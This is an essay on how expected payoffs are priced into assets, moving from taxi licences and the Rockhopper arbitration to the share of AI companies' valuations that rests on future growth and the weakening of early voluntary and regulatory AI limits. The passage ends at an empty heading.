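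The British oil company Rockhopper Exploration is an example of capitalization. Most of its value lies in Sea Lion, an oilfield north of the Falkland Islands that has never produced oil. In November 2026 Argentina, which claims the islands, asked an international tribunal to halt the project, and the judges refused by 18 votes to 3. Rockhopper's shares rose by about 12 per cent, bringing its market value to £734 million, according to Stockopedia's *Rockhopper clears latest Argentina hurdle*. The shareholders gained roughly £80 million more than a year before the first oil was due.

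A company can also fund development by selling shares priced on a project's expected value. Rockhopper's market value had nearly doubled since July 2025 while its share price rose by only 10 per cent, because it had sold new shares to fund its part of the project. Infobae's *Luego del revés argentino en el Tribunal del Mar, saltaron hasta 15%* (2026) reports that the field needs $1.8 billion of spending before it produces oil. A threat of prohibition can therefore make investors less willing to buy the shares and so slow a project before any law passes.

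### The transitional gains trap

Once a payoff has a price, the people who would lose from a ban may not be the people who gained from the technology. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1975) described this problem in government programmes that favour an industry. Such a programme enriches whoever is in the industry when it starts. The advantage then becomes part of the price of entry, so later entrants do no better than they would elsewhere, but they would still lose heavily if the programme ended.

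His main illustration was the taxi licence. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and the lack of competition lets each licence holder earn an extra $50,000 a year. If other investments return 5 per cent, a buyer will pay $1 million for a licence. The first owner, who got it for almost nothing, sells it and retires. The second owner earns $50,000 a year on $1 million, which is an ordinary return. If the city then removes the limit, the second owner loses $1 million and the first loses nothing.

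The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that one New York taxi licence sold for $1.26 million, and that licence prices there rose by more than 2,700 per cent between 1975 and 2013.

Giving owners notice protects only part of a licence's value. Kay (2004), in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, asks who would buy an asset that is certain to lose its value. In Kay's example, if the city announced that it would remove the limit on taxis in five years, the price of a licence would fall at once from $1 million to about $216,000, the value of five more years of extra income. Kay also describes a scheme in Dublin that gave established operators new licences to sell, so they gained something from the extra competition.

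The trap can be escaped, though. Ireland's High Court struck down the Dublin scheme in 2000, and the government then removed the limit. Licence holders lost most of what they had paid, and some later received modest hardship payments.

Buyers may also have allowed for the risk that the city would remove the limit. If they had seen a 5 per cent chance of this each year, they would have paid only $500,000 for the licence and earned 10 per cent a year while the limit lasted. The extra return would have paid them for bearing the risk, which weakens their case for compensation when the city removes the limit.

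### How far technology shares resemble taxi licences

Shares in a technology company can produce the same unfairness. If the technology is banned, founders who sold early keep their money, while the loss falls on later buyers, who paid a price that already included the hope of success and may have earned no unusual return. These buyers have a legitimate grievance even before the technology has benefited anyone.

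A taxi licence earns its extra income from passengers, who pay higher fares. If the city removes the limit on licences, passengers keep that money, and people who could not find a taxi before also gain. A technology company's expected profit would come from something that does not exist yet, so a ban does not transfer that profit to anyone else. The harm the ban prevents is the only benefit to weigh against the owners' loss.

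The licence also pays its owner every year, whereas the machine in the first example had a 90 per cent chance of failing, in which case the investors would have lost their $386 billion even if the government had not acted. A licence has only one use, while a company can often put its engineers and equipment to other uses. A limit that binds every competitor may even make existing products more profitable, as a cap on CFCs could have done for chemical companies.

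### Expectations in American law

Owners who lose an expected income can ask a court for compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, so judges must decide when a ban on a future use amounts to taking property.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and planned a 50-storey office building on top of it. A developer had agreed to pay the company at least $3 million a year once the tower was finished. The city had made the station a protected landmark, and its preservation commission refused permission.

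The US Supreme Court said that judges should consider the economic impact of a rule, especially how far it interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. It ruled six to three against Penn Central. The company could still use the station as it always had, earn a reasonable return from it, and transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites. The Court considered the property as a whole and did not treat the air above the roof as a separate asset that the city had wiped out.

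However, a law that defeats an owner's expectations can sometimes be a taking. The justices cited a 1922 case about a coal company that had sold some land but kept the right to mine beneath it. Pennsylvania then forbade mining that would make the houses above sink. The Court found a taking because the law made it almost impossible for the company to use a right it had specifically kept.

An established American company would therefore probably get no compensation for a ban on its next product if it could still sell its current ones. A start-up with only one product could argue that the ban had left it with nothing, but that argument might also fail. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including objects that people had acquired legally, and gave little weight to the profits their owners had hoped for.

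### Rockhopper v. Italy

Foreign investors may have stronger protection under a treaty. Rockhopper, the company with the Falklands oilfield, also wanted to produce oil from Ombrina Mare, a field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Its claim against Italy is one of the clearest cases of a company seeking compensation for profits it had never earned.

The field's earlier owners had found oil and applied for permission to produce it in 2008. Local people protested, and in 2010 Italy banned drilling near the coast. In 2012 it exempted pending applications from the ban. Rockhopper bought the company that owned the field in 2014 for about €36 million. The environment ministry approved the project in August 2015, but parliament removed the exemption that December. In January 2016 the economic ministry refused permission.

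Rockhopper brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. In August 2022 a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, awarded it about €190 million plus interest. Rockhopper had argued at length that Italy had frustrated its legitimate expectations, but the tribunal based its decision on Rockhopper's right to be granted permission. A 1994 decree gave the economic ministry fifteen days to grant permission once the environment ministry had approved a project. The tribunal concluded that Rockhopper had acquired this right in August 2015, that the right was "no mere hope or aspiration", and that Italy had taken it without paying. The arbitrator Italy appointed agreed, but added that he would have rejected a claim based on expectations alone, because nobody had promised Rockhopper the permission.

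Expectations mattered much more when the tribunal calculated the damages. It used discounted cash flow, which applies the same arithmetic as the $10 trillion example to each year's expected income. Italy objected that a field with no production had no cash flow to discount, and put its value at €13 million. According to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*, Rockhopper claimed €275 million, and the tribunal settled on €184 million, the company's estimate from before the purchase. The rest of the award was for decommissioning costs.

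The €184 million was about five times what Rockhopper had paid two years earlier for the whole business. If the field was worth €184 million with permission and nothing without it, a price of €36 million implied a roughly one in five chance of permission. The tribunal treated the permission as certain because it thought the ministry's approval had made it so. If Italy had refused a few months earlier, before that approval, Rockhopper would have had a much weaker case.

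An ICSID committee annulled the award in June 2025 because Charles Poncet, the arbitrator Rockhopper had appointed, had not disclosed his past convictions in Italy. Italian courts convicted him in the 1990s over his work as a lawyer in a matter linked to a bank's collapse, and Italy's highest court later annulled the convictions because too much time had passed. In its *Decision on Annulment* (2025), the committee held that an observer could reasonably doubt his independence in a case against Italy. It expressed no opinion on whether the tribunal had decided the claim correctly.

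By then, Rockhopper had even exchanged the award for a series of payments, some of which depended on the award surviving Italy's challenge. OE Digital's *Rockhopper Sells Italian Assets and Instates Ombrina Mare Insurance Policy* reports that the company also bought insurance to guarantee itself at least €31 million if Italy succeeded.

Rockhopper has resubmitted its claim, and IISD expects the outcome to influence how other states end fossil fuel production (*New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*, 2026). Such claims can fail, as one did in July 2026 when another tribunal rejected a British company's €598.7 million claim under the same treaty over Slovenia's 2022 ban on fracking (Simson, *Slovenia Defeats $684M Claim Over Fracking Ban*, 2026).

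On the first tribunal's reasoning, a government risks having to pay a large award once it gives a company a right to proceed, which may be years before production starts. A ban adopted before anyone holds such a right is much less likely to lead to a large award. This supports early restraint, but the reason is the timing of the right rather than the arrival of the payoff.

### Who can bear the loss

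Investors can protect themselves from a ban by diversifying, but workers and users cannot. A pension fund with 2 per cent of its money in the company from the first example would lose 2 per cent if a government banned the machine. A taxi driver who had borrowed $700,000 to buy a $1 million licence would lose his savings and still owe the bank. Workers cannot spread the risk of unemployment across a hundred jobs, and a patient who depends on a medicine cannot make up for its loss by owning other investments.

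If the loss of $386 billion were spread evenly over 100 million savers, each would lose $3,860, which would annoy them but not ruin them. Some might even support the ban. The pension fund would gain overall if the ban spared its other investments an expected loss of just over 2 per cent.

But ownership is rarely spread so evenly. A founder with a tenth of the company would lose $38.6 billion, and could spend a great deal on lobbying and still lose less than that. Employees paid partly in shares would risk both their jobs and their savings. So most of the resistance to an early ban is likely to come from a few people with a lot at stake, who are easier to outvote than millions of users but much better organised.

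An expected payoff can also disappear without a ban. New York kept its taxi licences, but Uber and similar services took many of the passengers. According to Living Economics, an economics teaching site, the licence market in large American cities nearly collapsed, and lenders foreclosed on owners who could not repay. Many of the owners were drivers, and they had more political influence than scattered shareholders usually do. In 2021, after some of them went on hunger strike, New York agreed to guarantee reduced loans.

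A technology company's investors seldom get such help when a rival overtakes it or its engineers fail. If the chance of building the $10 trillion machine fell from 10 to 2 per cent, the company's value would fall from $386 billion to $77 billion, and a ban adopted then would cost its owners only $77 billion. A ban therefore costs owners more when their expectations are higher. The cost may be lowest just after a crash, but people may also see less need for a ban then, because the machine looks less likely to work.

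## How much of AI companies' market value is expectation

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, although it had made an operating loss in the previous quarter, so investors were paying for profits they expected later. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, is worth more than twice as much but already makes enormous profits. Because of capitalization, both companies' owners could lose heavily from a limit on AI, but Anthropic's owners would mostly lose profits that the company has not yet earned.

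### Splitting a price into earnings and growth

Analysts often divide the price of a company into two parts:

price = current earnings ÷ required return + present value of growth opportunities.

Current earnings are the company's annual profit now. The required return is the annual rate investors could get from other investments with similar risk. Dividing current earnings by the required return gives what investors would pay for the company if its profit stayed the same forever. The present value of growth opportunities is the rest of the company's market value.

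*The Simple Test To See Through AI Stock Hype* (Joseph, 2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that reliably earns $100,000 a year. If investors require a 10 per cent annual return, the shop's current earnings are worth $1 million. A buyer who pays $1.6 million is therefore paying $600,000, or 37.5 per cent of the price, for expected growth, such as new branches.

Most share prices reflect some expected growth. Joseph reports an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that expected growth accounted for an average of 35 per cent of the price of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 1961 and 2025. By the end of 2025, the figure was in the mid-50s.

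The formula works badly when current earnings are a poor guide to what the existing business can earn. Anthropic counts the cost of training its next model as an expense, so it might make a large profit if it stopped training new models, but it would soon lose customers. Brightman (2026), in *Moat or Mirage?*, notes that leading models routinely become obsolete within 12 months. Part of the training cost therefore maintains the existing business and part pays for growth, and outsiders cannot tell how much goes to each.

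The formula also treats this year's profit as permanent, which is itself an expectation, and a risky one during a boom, when earnings may be temporarily high. It also counts inflation as growth. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year and profit only keeps up with them, a company is worth 13.3 times this year's earnings at a 10 per cent return, rather than the 10 times the formula gives.

### Anthropic's price and its profits

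Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest flotation on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, so it includes shares the company may issue later. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) counts about 13.2 billion existing shares, worth $1.1 trillion. The remaining value comes from 1.77 billion employee share options, 1.07 billion shares promised to employees and 2.05 billion shares reserved for grants not yet made. Without those reserved shares, the total is about $1.3 trillion.

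In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reportedly made an operating profit of slightly less than $1 billion. Four such quarters would bring in about $3.9 billion a year. At a required return of 10 per cent, that supports a value of $39 billion, which is under 3 per cent of $1.5 trillion and under 4 per cent of $1.1 trillion. Growth has to justify the rest. Even this is generous, because operating profit leaves out tax and interest. The company also made an operating loss of $693 million over the first half of the year as a whole, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*

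In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent to $16.96 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. On those results, its whole price depends on future growth.

One quarter's profit may be a poor guide to a company whose revenue is growing this fast. Suppose instead that Anthropic could keep 30 per cent of its revenue as profit, roughly the operating margin of Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so it would earn $20 billion, which would support a value of $204 billion, or 14 per cent of the price. By the end of October its run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had reached $81 billion, which would support $243 billion, or 16 per cent. Even at that margin, expected growth accounts for about 85 per cent of the price.

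Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* attributes most of it to notes that investors could convert into shares, rather than to running the business. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. Much of the loss therefore arose because investors had come to expect more from Anthropic.

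Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). The rise added about $250 billion to the company's fully diluted value, although its earnings had not changed.

### The revenue a price implies

Another way to measure expectation is to ask how much a company would have to sell to justify its price. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, does this in *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, a presentation from late 2025. For a company that has settled into steady growth, his method amounts to

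revenue needed = price × (required return − growth) ÷ (profit margin × share of profit paid out × (1 + growth)).

Nvidia had recently been worth $5 trillion. Damodaran assumed a required return of 9 per cent, growth of 4 per cent a year and Nvidia's very high profit margin of 53 per cent. Nvidia could pay out about 94 per cent of its profit and still grow at that rate. It would then need revenue of $483 billion a year to justify the $5 trillion value. If it took five years to reach that level and paid its owners only 2 per cent a year in the meantime, their investment would have to grow by 7 per cent a year to give them the 9 per cent return, and the revenue needed would rise to $678 billion a year.

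By the same method, Anthropic needs revenue of about $320 billion a year to justify its $1.5 trillion value, assuming a required return of 10 per cent, growth of 4 per cent, a 30 per cent margin and nine tenths of profit paid out. If it takes five years to start paying shareholders, it needs about $516 billion a year by then, more than six times its October run rate, so revenue would have to grow by about 45 per cent a year. Such growth is conceivable, since Anthropic's first-half revenue was more than 13 times what it had been a year earlier, but $516 billion is more than Nvidia now sells in a year. If competition halved the margin to 15 per cent, Anthropic would need over $1 trillion.

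Damodaran's main worry was that the market may be too small for all AI companies to reach the revenue their prices require, even though investors may reasonably believe that any one of them could. At the time, Anthropic was priced at $350 billion on yearly revenue of $7 billion, and he thought that investors in these companies were collectively overreaching. Anthropic's revenue run rate has since grown more than tenfold, so his doubts look premature in its case. But the combined revenue these companies need is still a problem. On the same assumptions as Anthropic, its rival OpenAI would need about $430 billion in yearly revenue to justify its latest price, and the two together would need nearly $950 billion.

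### Profits more than ten years away

Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2026 that about 75 per cent of the equity value of large American companies came from profits expected more than ten years in the future.

Modest growth is enough to put most of a company's value more than ten years in the future. If investors require an annual return of 8 per cent and a company's payouts grow by 5 per cent a year, the share of value beyond year ten is (1.05 ÷ 1.08)^10, or 75 per cent. Even if payouts never grow and investors require 10 per cent, the share is 39 per cent. The value of a soft-drinks maker can therefore depend heavily on distant payouts without anyone considering the company a gamble.

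Anthropic's value might depend even less on profits more than ten years away. Suppose it earned $20 billion this year, raised its profit by 30 per cent a year for ten years and paid all of it out. At a 10 per cent return, those ten years of profit would be worth about $560 billion today, leaving 63 per cent of the $1.5 trillion to come from later years. That is less than Goldman's average, although growth accounts for about 86 per cent of the price by the earlier formula. The growth figure is higher because it includes any profit above today's level, even next year's. Investors in Anthropic are betting more on very fast growth soon, and less on long-term survival, than investors in an ordinary large company.

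But the example assumes a profit that Anthropic does not yet make. The longer Anthropic takes to become profitable, the more of its price depends on profits in the distant future.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still privately owned, so its price is visible mainly when it raises money. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists OpenAI's funding rounds this year. In February, OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, at a value of $730 billion before the new money. In March, it announced $122 billion at a value of $852 billion. These look like two stages of one round, since $730 billion plus $122 billion is $852 billion.

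In the autumn, OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but then cut its target to $15–20 billion. Investors reportedly sent the first $11 billion on 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* later reported that the round totaled $15 billion. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation from the company.

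A private valuation is weaker evidence of a company's value than a share price. Investors who put in $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion bought 1.2 per cent of OpenAI, and nobody knows what the rest would sell for. Private investors also often negotiate protections that ordinary shareholders do not have.

OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss, which excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, was $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI's current earnings therefore support none of its price. If it had a 30 per cent margin, its earnings would support $120 billion, or about 10 per cent of the price.

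Elon Musk's company xAI had much less revenue relative to its valuation. Damodaran cited an estimate that the owners' stake was worth $230 billion in November 2025, when yearly revenue, including that of the social network X, was $3.2 billion. Even at a 30 per cent margin, that revenue would have supported a valuation of less than $10 billion, about 4 per cent of the estimate. The company has since merged with SpaceX and no longer has a separate valuation.

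### Nvidia

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Mint reports that Nvidia's shares trade at 9.8 times the earnings analysts forecast, down from 25 times at the start of the year. Investors who require a 10 per cent return would pay 10 times earnings for a company that never grew again. Growth therefore explains none of Nvidia's share price, and investors may expect its profits to shrink.

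Other reports give higher multiples, such as the figure of about 13 in a 27 November note by the brokerage JM Financial (cited in NDTV Profit, 2026). A rise in Nvidia's share price could explain the difference. The stock closed at $125.53 on 20 November and $165.05 on 23 November, after the board brought back Jensen Huang, its co-founder, who had resigned as chief executive 11 days earlier. If analysts expected earnings of $12.80 a share, the multiple was 9.8 before his return and 12.9 after it.

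But Mint describes 9.8 as the multiple after Huang came back. At $165 a share, that would require forecast earnings of nearly $17 a share. The analysts may have been looking further ahead. Forecasts differed in mid-November, when the shares cost about $160. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Now Trades Cheaper Than PepsiCo* gave a multiple of about 11 from Bank of America, and International Business Times' *Is Nvidia Stock Still a Buy?* gave about 12.

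At 13 times forecast earnings, growth accounts for 23 per cent of the price. But the forecasts already include some growth. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock hits decade-low valuation despite strong AI demand and earnings growth* puts Nvidia's shares at about 16 times past earnings, and at that multiple growth accounts for 38 per cent of the price.

| | Earnings used | Value they support | Growth's share of the price |
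|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, $1.5 trillion** | Second-quarter operating profit | $39 billion | 97% |
| | Third-quarter operating loss | None | 100% |
| | 30% of third-quarter revenue | $204 billion | 86% |
| **OpenAI, $1.25 trillion** | Third-quarter operating loss | None | 100% |
| | 30% of third-quarter revenue | $120 billion | 90% |
| **xAI, $230 billion (2025)** | 30% of yearly revenue | $10 billion | 96% |
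| **Nvidia** | Forecast, at a multiple of 9.8 | The whole price | None |
| | Forecast, at a multiple of 13 | 77% of the price | 23% |
| | Past year, at a multiple of 16 | 62% of the price | 38% |

Nvidia's value could still fall if expectations changed, despite its low multiple. Tim Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, calculated in November that the share price implied that growth would stop after 2028 and profit margins would fall by about 15 percentage points. He called this "incredibly draconian" and recommended the shares, but the multiple may be low because investors do not believe the forecasts.

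The forecasts are open to some doubt because they assume that spending on AI will keep rising. Nvidia gets about 93 per cent of its revenue from data centres, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia stock surges 33% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (2026). JM Financial expects the four largest American cloud companies to raise their capital spending from about $730 billion in 2026 to $935 billion in 2027. In the September quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

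AI laboratories have made some of the largest long-term commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion on it over the coming decades, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). That is 11 times its run rate, so it can meet this commitment only if it grows a great deal or keeps raising money. Nvidia helps finance its customers. Its stakes in private companies have reached $47.9 billion, and it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases.

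Nvidia's profits are therefore real, but some of its customers pay with money from investors who hope for future profits from AI. If that hope faded, Nvidia's earnings would fall too. If half of its forecast earnings disappeared when the boom ended, the remaining half would support only about half of the price, even at a multiple of 9.8.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October and then fell for weeks, as did those of most companies that supply AI. The Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, fell by 10 per cent in the week before Huang returned. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that this was the index's worst week since 2020 and cost shareholders more than $4 trillion. JM Financial's note of 27 November compared how far markets had fallen from their peaks that year.

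| | Fall from 2026 peak |
|---|---|
| **SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips** | About 65% |
| **SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI** | About 65% |
| **South Korean shares (Kospi)** | 48.5% |
| **American chip companies** | 40.1% |
| **Chinese technology shares (STAR 50)** | About 40% |
| **Taiwanese shares (Taiex)** | 23.3% |
| **Japanese shares (Nikkei)** | 21.7% |
| **Large American companies (S&P 500)** | 8.1% |

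Shares in chipmakers and companies that finance AI fell much further than the American market as a whole. After the rebound on 23 November, Nvidia's shares were still about 31 per cent below their record. The market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also fell from 28 times its profits at the start of the year to about 18 times.

JM Financial blamed the fall in share prices on higher borrowing costs, political resistance to data centres and doubts about how companies were paying for the centres. The yield on ten-year American government bonds had reached 5.04 per cent, and voters had favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Falling profits were not the cause. Mint reports that analysts raised their forecast for AMD, another chip designer, by 23 per cent after the end of September, while its shares lost 31 per cent.

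Higher interest rates reduce the value of distant profits most. Raising the required return from 10 to 11 per cent takes 17 per cent off the value of a profit due in 20 years, but less than 1 per cent off one due next year. If interest rates had been the main cause of the slump, companies with profits far in the future should have lost the most value. But some of the heaviest losses were at chipmakers that were already earning a great deal, and Anthropic sold its shares above its planned price range that same week. OpenAI had to accept less than it wanted, but its reported value was still 47 per cent higher than in March.

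That pattern better fits a fear that chipmakers' current profits will not last. Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights told Mint that data-centre operators had committed to 171 gigawatts of new computing capacity, while forecasters expected AI to need only 83 gigawatts more by 2030. If he is right, companies will eventually stop buying so many chips. Joe Maher of Capital Economics offered another explanation, that technology companies have issued record amounts of new shares and investors may not want to buy them all at the old prices.

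Huang's resignation on 12 November, after a personal scandal, made the fall worse but came more than a month after it began. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) reports that his return added about $1 trillion to Nvidia's value in a day. Nvidia's earnings had not changed over the weekend, so either investors thought Huang made a large difference to how long its profits would last, or panic had depressed the price before he returned. Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by Croucher, favoured the second explanation.

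### What users already receive

None of these prices measures what AI is worth to the people who use it. Revenue gives some indication, since customers presumably expect a product to be worth at least what they pay for it. Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, compared with just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by usage and have made few long-term commitments. Most of them could leave if the product disappointed them, although some may still be experimenting.

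Revenue does not reflect use by people who pay nothing. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than a billion of whom use it for free.

Economists can estimate such benefits by asking people how much money they would need to go without a product. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI and put the benefit to American consumers at about $97 billion in 2024. They estimated that about 82 million users would want about $98 each, on average, to give it up for a month. The estimate covers only one country and is old for a technology that changes so quickly. The mug experiments suggest that it may also be too high as a measure of what people would pay. But how much money users would need to give up AI is the right kind of question for judging how strongly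 they would resist losing it.

A benefit of $97 billion a year that lasted for ever would be worth $970 billion at a 10 per cent return, or close to two thirds of Anthropic's fully diluted price. Users' stake may therefore already be as large as some of the owners' expectations, even though the laboratories make losses.

Investors cover those losses, so they pay for part of what users receive. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Some of that spending is for future models, but OpenAI has also cut prices to win customers. If investors became less hopeful about future profits, OpenAI might have to raise its prices or limit its free service, and users would lose benefits they have now.

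### Who owns the shares

Large technology companies own much of the AI laboratories. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and a group of companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the offer price. Several of these companies also sell Anthropic computing power. Anyone who owns shares in Amazon or Alphabet, perhaps through a pension, indirectly owns a little of Anthropic.

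The shares in the public offering make up only about 7 per cent of Anthropic's existing shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to a fifth of the offered shares for individual investors. Employees have far more at stake, with options and promised shares worth about $230 billion at the offer price, after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. They cannot yet sell much of this pay, so they cannot easily diversify.

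Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about $280 million of shares at the flotation. Like the first owner of Tullock's taxi licence, they will keep that money whatever happens. But they sold only a small part of their holdings, and a single special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to reports on the draft prospectus. The new shareholders could lose a great deal from a limit on AI, but they cannot outvote the founders if the founders support one.

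## Limits on AI that were set before they applied

Anthropic's founders can outvote their new shareholders, but their votes protect a limit only while they still want it. Between 2018 and 2024, three AI companies, the American government and the European Union each adopted a limit on AI that required little or no sacrifice at first. By August 2026, they had removed, weakened or postponed all five. These cases are well known partly because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often such limits fail, but they can help show what had changed by the time each limit began to matter.

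### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors but limited their returns. Returns for the first investors were "capped at 100x their investment", and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns limited payouts but did not restrict what the company could build. The cap cost investors nothing in 2019, because there were no profits to share, and OpenAI was still losing money when it dropped the cap in 2025.

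A cap can put investors off before it limits any payout. Suppose a stake has a 1 per cent chance of paying 500 times its cost and a 20 per cent chance of paying five times its cost. Without a cap, the expected payout is 5 + 1, or six times the cost. With a cap of 100 times the cost, it is 1 + 1, or twice the cost. The cap removes two thirds of the expected payout, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that it never applies.

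Investors pressed for a change once OpenAI needed much larger sums. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to cut a planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did now that the field had many strong companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) In October 2025 investors received ordinary shares with no cap. The non-profit gave up its claim to everything above the cap and received about 26 per cent of the company. This leaves the non-profit better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off if OpenAI earns the enormous profits the cap was meant for.

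### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

Google made no weapons, so it had no product to withdraw. It may still have lost some business because of the pledge. Google let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

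Other AI companies moved towards military work in 2024. OpenAI deleted its blanket ban on military uses in January, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies in November. Google removed its list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons.

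In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Google, $200 million is less than a thousandth of its parent company's yearly revenue, and the work might not have broken the old pledge. If Google dropped the pledge for money, it was probably hoping for much larger contracts later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they might be, and listed the safeguards for each level. The company promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Its models were then at the second level, and it already had the safeguards for that level, so the promise did not delay any work.

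Anthropic's promise to pause came close to applying in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it switched on the safeguards for the third level. It did not need to pause because those safeguards were ready. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the old standard would have forced a delay.

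Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was immature, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the higher-level safeguards by itself. The Next Web notes that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic also withheld its most powerful model from the public, then released it.

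### The American reporting threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic calculations). A company planning to train such a model had to tell the government its plans, who held the finished model, and the results of its safety tests. The order did not forbid anyone to train or release a model.

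No known model was that large at the time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. The first model that Epoch believes exceeded the threshold is xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Elon Musk had announced in early January that the first stage of its training was complete, so a model had probably exceeded the threshold a few weeks before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

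The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. After the order was revoked, the White House complained of unnecessary government control over AI.

However, a California law from September 2025, SB 53, reused the threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and requires the larger developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators adopted it after models had passed the threshold, when AI companies were earning far more than in 2023.

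### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. The systems it classes as high-risk include software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or marks exams. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and design each system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use".

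Companies were already selling such software in 2024. The only reason the duties did not yet apply to them was that legislators had allowed time to prepare. Companies had until 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and until August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards for how to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. The same law tightened the Act in one respect by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

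### Pauses while revenue was rising

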